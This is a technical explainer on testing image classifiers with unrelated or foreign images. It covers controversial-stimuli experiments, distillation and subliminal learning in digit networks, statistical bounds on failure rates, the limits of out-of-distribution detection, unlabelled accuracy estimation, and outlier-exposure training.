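DivDis works best on this benchmark at a mix rate of about 50% because its loss penalises mutual information between the classifiers. At that rate the word and the expression are independent, so the mutual information between a perfect word classifier and a perfect expression classifier is 0. It rises to 0.37 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.64 at 1%. When mismatches are rare, the loss therefore penalises the pair of classifiers that the benchmark requires.

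### Why a chicken can't settle the question

All these methods need images in which the competing features come apart. The example of cows and camels shows what happens with an unrelated photograph:

| Photograph | Animal classifier | Background classifier | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | cow |
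| Chicken on sand | cow or camel | camel | none |

The two classifiers label the cow on sand differently, and it has a correct label, so it can show which classifier to keep. The chicken on sand has no correct label, and the purpose of an animal classifier doesn't determine what the answer should be. If the two classifiers disagree about the chicken, they do differ, but the difference may not affect how they label cows and camels.

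Using unrelated photographs as the unlabelled set for DivDis could therefore give misleading results. Two heads could both recognise cows by the background, yet satisfy the loss by giving independent answers on photographs of chickens, for instance if one responds to colour and the other to texture. They would look diverse on the unlabelled set, but both would fail on a cow in the desert.

Unrelated photographs are more helpful when they contain only one of the competing features. Pictures of empty grass and empty sand can show that a single model uses the background, just as pictures of bird feeders revealed a feature of the class "hummingbird". To choose between two models, the tester needs pictures of the unusual combinations themselves. For a digit reader, these might be 7s with a crossbar or digits written with a thick marker.

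### Human judgements as the missing labels

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) compared models on images that had no predetermined labels. They searched for images that two models classify differently, then asked people what they saw. If one model detects a 7 but no 3 in an image, and the other detects a 3 but no 7, at least one must be wrong, whatever people answer.

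The models had a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so they could detect several digits or none. To find an image that model A would see as a 7 but not a 3, and model B as a 3 but not a 7, Golan and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise a score. The score was the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, one minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. For example, if A gives 0.90 to the 7 and 0.10 to the 3, while B gives 0.80 to the 3 and 0.15 to the 7, the four numbers are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the score is 0.80. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

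Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models in this way. Thirty people looked at 720 of the resulting images, 20 for each pair of models, along with 100 ordinary test digits. For each image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, and they could give all ten low ratings. The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's outputs and each person's ratings.

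When researchers set two standard classifiers against each other, people usually saw nothing recognizable in the images, which counted against both classifiers. One of them still detected digits in such patterns even though it had also trained on a varied set of non-digit images. The model that best matched human ratings learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a new image by how well each digit's model explains it. On the ordinary test digits, however, the standard classifiers matched people better.

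A second experiment tested seven CIFAR-10 models. It used 420 images found by search for each of two groups of 30 people, as well as some ordinary photographs. The model that best predicted people's ratings was trained both to classify images and to learn their distribution. In both experiments, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

Golan and colleagues used one trained network per model, so some of the differences between models could be due to the random seed. Because they searched for images on which models disagree, their results also don't show how often models disagree on ordinary photographs. But their approach is easy to apply to a fixed probe set. The tester can compute the same score for existing photographs, pick those on which two models differ most, and show them to people who are free to answer "no digit". People will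 give that answer for most unrelated photographs, and a model that confidently detects a digit in those photographs is wrong by this standard.

### Learning a task from one photograph

A model's outputs on unrelated images also contain information about the task it was trained for. One way to measure how much is *distillation*, in which a student network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. If the student learns to recognise objects that never appeared in its training images, the information must have come from the teacher's outputs.

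Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, took this to an extreme by using a single picture, such as a detailed view of a city. They cut it into many patches, which they rotated, skewed and recoloured. The student started from random weights and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for these patches and for mixtures of them. It saw no other images and no correct labels. The table shows the accuracy of the teacher and the best student on the real test photographs:

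| Task | Classes | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78.1% | 73.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 69.5% | 69.0% |

The ImageNet student was a larger network than its teacher. Almost none of the thousand classes appear in the city picture, so most of the labels the teacher gave to patches of it were wrong or meaningless. The student still learned enough from them about how the teacher responds to edges, textures and shapes to recognise objects such as pandas.

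The choice of picture made a large difference to accuracy. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, a student trained on patches of a picture full of animals reached 66.1%, compared with 39.7% for a view of space and 19.5% for random noise. Training on noise gave 69.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, but only 0.1% on ImageNet, which is no better than guessing. Detailed photographs therefore seem to reveal much more about a classifier than noise does, at least when its task is complex.

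The probabilities of the less likely classes also matter. When the ImageNet student received only the teacher's top label for each patch, its accuracy fell from 69.0% to 43.8%. Even the top labels alone contain a lot of information, but the student needs a long training run to extract it, so a histogram of answers doesn't show it directly.

The student has trained only on patches, so real photographs are the foreign images for it. Asano and Saeed found that a CIFAR-10 student's confidence varied much more on real photographs than on the patches and was sometimes extremely high. They suggest that a real object may trigger many learned features at once.

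### The subliminal learning experiment with digits

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a student network can learn to read digits from a teacher's outputs that do not represent digits. Both networks had a few extra outputs besides the usual ten. The teacher learned from labelled MNIST digits using the usual ten, and nothing in its training specified what the extra ones should be. The student then learned to match only the extra outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student with three extra outputs reached over 50% accuracy on the test digits.

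Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. Each student started from the same random weights as its teacher and trained on 60,000 images of uniform noise, with no images of digits. The students' mean accuracy was 55.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points and a range from 26% to 76%.

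The student has to share its starting weights with the teacher. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested this with a smaller network:

| Student | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same starting weights, no training | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, only the extra output layer trained | 8.4% |
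| Same starting weights, only the shared layers trained | 73.1% |

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of slopes that says how the extra outputs for a noise image respond to small changes in the weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step of size η to reduce the squared difference then changes the student's weights by

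s = η JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step and the teacher's change is Δ · s = η|JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If the teacher took a single step to reduce its errors on digits, the student's step also reduces them or, to a first approximation, leaves them unchanged. If the networks start from different weights, the difference between them consists mostly of random numbers unrelated to digits, so the argument no longer applies.

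Real training takes many steps, and the calculation covers only the first. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured whether each later step also pointed in a direction that would improve digit recognition. On average, 78% of steps did, but only slightly. The mean cosine between the step and the direction that would most improve digit recognition was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they removed this small component from every step, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. The student had evidently learned to read digits through this slight but persistent alignment.

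This result is compatible with that of Asano and Saeed, whose students started from their own random weights and often had a different design. Those students learned from the outputs for the real classes, which mean the same thing in any network. The extra outputs in the digit experiment have no shared meaning, so only a network with the same starting weights can learn from them. Noise also worked better than real digits for Li and colleagues but was the worst choice for Asano and Saeed, probably because a student with its own starting weights has to learn useful visual features from the pictures, and noise contains few.

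When comparing models, a tester should find out whether they started from the same weights. Two networks fine-tuned from the same published model may agree on unrelated photographs because of that common origin, even if their later training data had little in common. The BiT networks, which all started from one trained network, disagreed with one another less often than the ResNets did. But they were also more accurate, so the comparison can't show how much of their agreement came from the shared starting weights.

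## Judging whether a model is safe on strange inputs

One photograph can prove that a classifier sometimes fails on unrelated images. Dupont's network, for example, labelled a photograph of a chicken as a 5 with 99.9% confidence, which disproves the claim that it is never confident about pictures that aren't digits. The network might still be confident about such pictures only rarely, and testing that would require counting its confident answers over many of them. No number of photographs can prove that a classifier never fails on unrelated images, because one that is unsure about the chicken may still be confident about the next picture.

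### What a clean result can support

Suppose a tester decides in advance that any confidence above 99% is a failure, then finds no failures in n randomly chosen probe images. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Probe images | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
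|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% |

A digit reader that receives 10,000 unrelated images a day could pass the test on 3,000 images and still fail about ten times a day.

The bound applies only to images drawn in the same way as the probe set. If all 3,000 images show animals, and animals make up 90% of the foreign images in use, the test provides no information about the other 10%. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.1% + 10%, or about 10.1%, and testing more animals would hardly lower it. Images may also fail in groups. If they come from 30 categories, and all the images in a category pass or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of failing categories is 9.5%. Results on one probe set may not predict results on another.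 The ImageNet network EVA02-L, with the best detector for each set, accepted 16.9% of the images in NINCO but 65.0% of those in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

A classifier that is rarely confident about anything will also pass. In the earlier softmax temperature example, doubling T lowered the confidence on a typical test digit from 99.96% to 94.3%, so even ordinary digits would seldom reach 99%. Anyone reporting a clean result also needs to report the share of real digits that reach the same threshold.

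### Doubt between known classes

Low confidence on a foreign image is reassuring only if it indicates that the image is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that it doesn't. A classifier's probabilities measure uncertainty about *which* trained class an image belongs to, but detecting an unfamiliar image requires determining whether it belongs to any of them. For example, a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 should get about 50% for each, although it is a familiar kind of image. An image of a chicken that happens to have the features of a 5 will get a high probability for 5. Ranking the two by confidence would therefore make the digit look more unfamiliar than the chicken.

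The extended version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describes experiments on both kinds of error. In one, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in its training required it to tell the two apart. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, smaller and trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

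To find out how much of the problem lies in the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier fitted to labelled features from both familiar and foreign images, and tested it on new images from the same two sources. No ordinary detector has this information. For ImageNet networks, even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from those in ImageNet-OOD, the set of similar but untrained categories. With features from the largest network they tested, a vision transformer trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's error (one minus its AUROC) was still more than 5%.

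Li and colleagues treat this remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear and a detector with a curved boundary could in principle separate some images that a linear one can't.

A Mahalanobis detector can also make errors because it uses every direction in the features, when only a few may distinguish a given foreign set. Li and colleagues let the detector keep only the 32 to 256 main directions that worked best for each foreign set. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. A developer who doesn't know which foreign images to expect therefore can't choose the right directions.

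Many ImageNet photographs show several trained classes at once, such as a desk with a computer keyboard on it, and classifiers tend to be less confident about these. When Li and colleagues tested how well detectors based on the logits could separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A detector that rejects uncertain images will therefore also reject many cluttered scenes of familiar objects.

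These detectors also performed at about chance on the "striped" category of Textures. Many of those pictures show zebras, so some of the confident answers may be correct, which weakens this evidence. The results on the hand-cleaned ImageNet-OOD don't have this problem. At the 95% threshold, a detector using a ResNet-50's confidence accepted 77.4% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The average acceptance rate over 14 networks and three foreign sets was 66.5%.

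### Other ways of asking the question

One could instead train a model of what familiar images look like and reject any image it considers improbable. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that improbability under such a model, like low confidence, is not the same as being foreign. Suppose familiar images have a value x drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign images have one drawn from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

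The correct model of the familiar images has its highest density at x = 0, so it ranks values by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, in effect ranks low values as familiar and high values as foreign, and has an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible. The correct model scores lower because values far below 0 are unusual for familiar images but even more unusual for foreign ones, and a model of the familiar images alone cannot represent that.

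Another proposal is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited familiar data, the networks would all converge on the same answer, so foreign images would no longer trigger the warning. They illustrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks in which only the last layer could vary, and detection got worse as the training data increased.

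This objection may matter less for whole networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNets on more than a million photographs, and the networks still disagreed with one another on half the images in ObjectNet. Evidently, even a large training set does not determine how a network will classify every unfamiliar image. But networks that have learned the same features can also agree on such an image.

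### The practical case for imperfect detectors

A detector that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if its results often match those of a detector that measures the right thing. Li and colleagues themselves describe confidence as simple, popular and highly competitive with newer scores, and they find that training first on many varied classes generally improves detection. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* also starts from the observation that existing detectors work reasonably well in practice.

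Balachandran discusses the position paper directly and regards his own results as complementary to it. He trained document classifiers with one class left out, then switched off different parts of each network and recorded how its features for a document changed. One detector learned from these measurements for familiar documents only. A linear classifier, like the oracle, learned from the same measurements with labels for both groups. These are their AUROCs:

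| Class left out | Familiar documents only | With labels for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Memos | 0.911 | 0.985 |
| Résumés | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Forms | 0.891 | 0.967 |
| Scientific documents | 0.818 | 0.959 |

The gap that Li and colleagues describe appears in every row, but the scores in the first column are also far above chance. In a harder case, where posts about Mac hardware were left out of a set of newsgroup posts, every detector trained only on familiar posts scored between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.882 for the classifier with labels. Detectors of this kind can therefore be good or nearly useless depending on the class, and a developer can't tell which without examples of that class.

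Whether a weak detector is worth using depends on how much harm its errors do. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are foreign, and its confidence threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. At the average rate that Li and colleagues measured, it rejects 335 of the foreign images along with 4,950 familiar ones, so only 6% of the rejected images are foreign. A person who checks every rejected image will check about 16 for each foreign one caught. The detector is therefore worth using if wrongly accepting a foreign image is at least 16 times as bad as having to check an image. That may be true of a medical scan but not of a photo album. This calculation ignores the benefit of rejecting some familiar images that the classifier would have got wrong.

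### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, treated the possibility of a reliable detector as a mathematical question. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, considers a set of possible situations, each with a source of familiar images and a source of foreign ones. The learning algorithm is trained only on the familiar images. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation as the number of training images grows.

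If the set includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable. One reason is that familiar and foreign images may overlap. A handwritten O and a handwritten 0 can have the same pixels, so a detector must give both the same answer. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is not learnable in some cases where the two sources never overlap. In those cases, a finite number of training images is compatible with many boundaries, and a foreign source may lie in any gap between the images.

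*A Closer Look* extends this result to a weaker, non-uniform guarantee. The earlier definition requires a single number of training images that is enough in every situation, while the weaker guarantee lets the number differ from one situation to another. Even the weaker guarantee is impossible if we know only that the two sources don't overlap.

The answer changes if every foreign image is more than a fixed distance τ from every possible familiar image. A model can then accept a new image if it is within τ of some training image and reject it otherwise. This rule never accepts a foreign image. With few training images, it may reject many familiar ones, but it rejects fewer as the training images cover more of the space. If all familiar images also lie within a region of limited size, one can calculate in advance how many training images are enough.

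That number may be far larger than the size of any real dataset. Suppose familiar images vary in 20 independent ways, such as slant and stroke width, and the training set has to include every combination of just three values for each. It would then need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, images.

Fang and colleagues conclude that detecting foreign images is learnable when they clearly differ from the familiar ones in both class and style, but that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The chicken is a favourable case for a digit reader because it differs from digits in both ways. However, the theory doesn't guarantee that a particular network's features will preserve the difference. Photographs of cats and dogs have different pixels, but the three-class network in the experiment above gave them nearly the same features.

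### Whether a digit reader owes the chicken an answer

One might object that none of this is a fault in the digit classifier, because nobody built it to classify chickens. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) makes this view precise by defining a model's *scope* as the kind of images it is meant to classify, and its generalisation as its answers on images within that scope. If the scope is handwritten digits, the model's answers on liver scans are irrelevant to how well it generalises.

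Being within a classifier's intended use is different from being close to its training data. The researchers considered the *convex hull* of a training set, which contains every image that can be made by blending training images in proportions that add up to 1. All the CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull, at an average distance of 10% of its diameter. When the researchers moved each test image to the nearest point of the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. A classifier therefore has to extrapolate even to do its ordinary job, so a developer who wants to excuse its answer on a picture of a chicken has to argue that the picture is outside the intended use, not merely outside the training data.

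Even so, Yousefzadeh and Mollick consider confident answers outside the scope a shortcoming of deep learning. For example, a CIFAR-10 model may label a radiology image a truck with 100% confidence. They suggest using distance from the convex hull to reject such images, and show that distance from the MNIST hull separates most CIFAR-10 images from digits. Brightness may explain much of this success, since they report that the CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull in pixel space are mostly white or black.

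The two positions are compatible if we distinguish the classifier from the system that contains it. The classifier's answer on a photograph of a chicken is irrelevant to a claim that it reads 98% of digits correctly, but it matters to a claim that a mail sorter is safe to run unattended, because the people who post letters decide what reaches the sorter's camera. A developer may put a separate filter in front of the classifier without changing the classifier, and the relevant test then covers both together. If the filter lets through 2% of foreign images and the classifier is confident about 60% of those, the system fails on 1.2% of foreign images. The developer has to measure the 60% on images that passed the filter, because these may look more like digits than the rest.

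Medical images are a more realistic example than chickens. In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a challenge in which entrants trained classifiers on close-up images of skin lesions from eight diagnostic categories. The test set also contained a ninth category, absent from the training data, for lesions that belonged to none of the eight. The correct answer for these foreign images was the ninth category, so the organisers could score the classifiers on them.

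The score was the average of the success rates for the nine categories, so a classifier that never chose "none of the others" could score at most 8/9, or 88.9%. But adding a detector did not guarantee a higher score. If a classifier is right on 80% of the lesions in each trained category, and a rejection threshold discards 5% of those correct answers, it loses 4 percentage points in each of eight categories. It then has to identify 32% of the foreign lesions to keep the same score. A clinic would weigh the errors differently, since missing a melanoma is much worse than sending a harmless spot to a dermatologist.

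The ninth category is a near semantic shift. Results for the chicken would be little help in predicting how a skin classifier handles a rare lesion that resembles a common one.

### Why unlabelled images don't reveal accuracy

Developers often want a single figure for a model's accuracy on new data, and several methods estimate this without labels. These methods were designed for images of the trained classes under changed conditions. They give meaningless answers when the class is new, so they don't work on a probe set of unrelated photographs.

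Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks. Earlier research had found that, for many changes in conditions, the accuracy of different models on the new images is close to a linear function of their accuracy on familiar ones, after a transformation Φ⁻¹ that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. (Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.) Baek and colleagues found that whenever this holds for accuracy, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line:

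Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + b

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can estimate a and b from the agreement line and use them in the accuracy line. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. With these values, a network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs is predicted to have 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to real accuracies, with a = 0.834 and b = −0.228, predicts 87.4%.

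A user can tell from agreement alone that the method's estimate is unreliable if agreement does not follow a line closely. This happened on images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, where accuracy did not follow a line closely either. But in all these tests, the correct answer was one of the trained classes. If two digit classifiers agree on 98% of digits and 54% of clothing photographs, the 54% is not evidence that either classifies any clothing correctly, because a digit is always the wrong answer for a clothing photograph.

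Garg and colleagues (2022) proposed *average thresholded confidence*, a method that requires only one model, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It uses labelled familiar images to find a confidence threshold t such that the share of these images above t equals the model's accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy on new images is the share of them above t. In their experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

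Dupont's network read about 98% of the test digits correctly. If 98% of those digits had a confidence above 75%, the method would set t at 75%. Since 88.9% of the unrelated clothing images also had a confidence above 75%, the method would estimate 88.9% accuracy on them, but the true accuracy is zero.

The error is harder to notice when foreign images are mixed with familiar ones. If 10% of the images reaching this network were clothing and the rest were digits, the estimated accuracy would be 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 88.9%, or 97.1%, while the true accuracy would be 88.2%.

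Garg and colleagues also prove that any method of estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled data must assume something, stated or not, about how the new data differ from the old. The same unlabelled images are compatible with different labels, and the model's accuracy depends on which labels are right. In general, identifying that accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier for the new data.

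Newer methods use more information but keep similar assumptions. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures. They found that the best ones combine confidence with *dispersity*, which is how evenly a model spreads its answers over the classes. Their most reliable measure uses the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table P that holds the model's probabilities, with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes:

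nuclear norm of P / √(n × min(n, k))

For ten images and ten digits, it has these values:

| Outputs for the ten images | Value |
|---|---|
| Certain, with a different digit each time | 1.00 |
| Certain, always a 5 | 0.32 |
| Ten equal probabilities each time | 0.10 |

A digit classifier that confidently assigned ten photographs of chickens to ten different digits would get the highest possible value. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the task to the "closed-set setting", and they describe detecting unseen classes as a separate goal.

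According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), performance estimates that rely only on the tested model become unreliable as conditions change, because the model's errors also bias the evidence behind the estimates. The paper proposes using a second, general-purpose model as well. This could help with photographs of chickens, but only if the second model can recognise a chicken and is allowed to give labels other than the ten digits.

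*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that the relation between images and labels is unchanged. Importance weighting, for example, gives more weight to labelled reference images that resemble the new data. If the new images show chickens and the reference images show digits, no reference image is suitable for extra weight. The paper addresses cases in which the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time.

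A tester can use a probe set to measure how often a system accepts images it should reject. To estimate the system's accuracy in use, someone has to label a sample of real inputs, with "none of these" as one of the options.

### Training a model to pass

Once a developer knows that a model will face a probe test, the obvious response is to train for it. In *outlier exposure*, the developer adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. For a digit classifier, the loss is

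L = average of −log p(correct digit) over familiar images + α × average of −(log p₀ + … + log p₉)/10 over outliers

where α sets the importance of the second part. An outlier with ten equal probabilities adds 2.30 to that part, before multiplying by α, while one that the network confidently labels a 5 at 99.9% adds 8.2. Training therefore pushes the outputs on outliers towards ten equal probabilities. For a balanced training set, these are the same outputs to which Kang and colleagues saw networks drift without such training.

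Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with α = 0.5 and a separate set of photographs, TIN-597, as the outliers. They trained networks with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds for each, and compared how well the networks detected new classes and recognised the trained classes under changed conditions.

Detection improved for most of the six foreign sets, which included street numbers, textures and scenes. It did not improve for MNIST digits, probably because they look so different from the photographs used as outliers. Accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it fell by more than 10% when the same classes appeared in corrupted images or in other photo collections. Training the networks to give less confident predictions on unfamiliar images had apparently also made them worse at recognising familiar objects that looked unusual.

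For many uses, this loss outweighs the gain. A digit reader will be given far more faint scans and digits written with unusual pens than photographs of chickens, and Li and colleagues point out that a model should usually cope with such variation rather than reject it. Their experiment covers one network design, one outlier set and one value of α, so the size of the loss may differ in other setups. A developer can check for it by measuring accuracy on blurred, faint and thickly drawn digits before and after the extra training. A detector added to a finished classifier avoids this loss because it leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but it may still reject too many unusual digits.

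How well an extra class for foreign images works also depends heavily on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with a third class of cups and skyscrapers to represent everything else. The third class worked well for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but badly for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

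Either kind of training also changes what a later probe test can show. If the developer used animal photographs as outliers, low confidence on a chicken is evidence only that the training worked on images of that kind. A fairer test uses foreign images from a different source. Someone who did not take part in the training should choose them, and the developer should not see them until the model is final.
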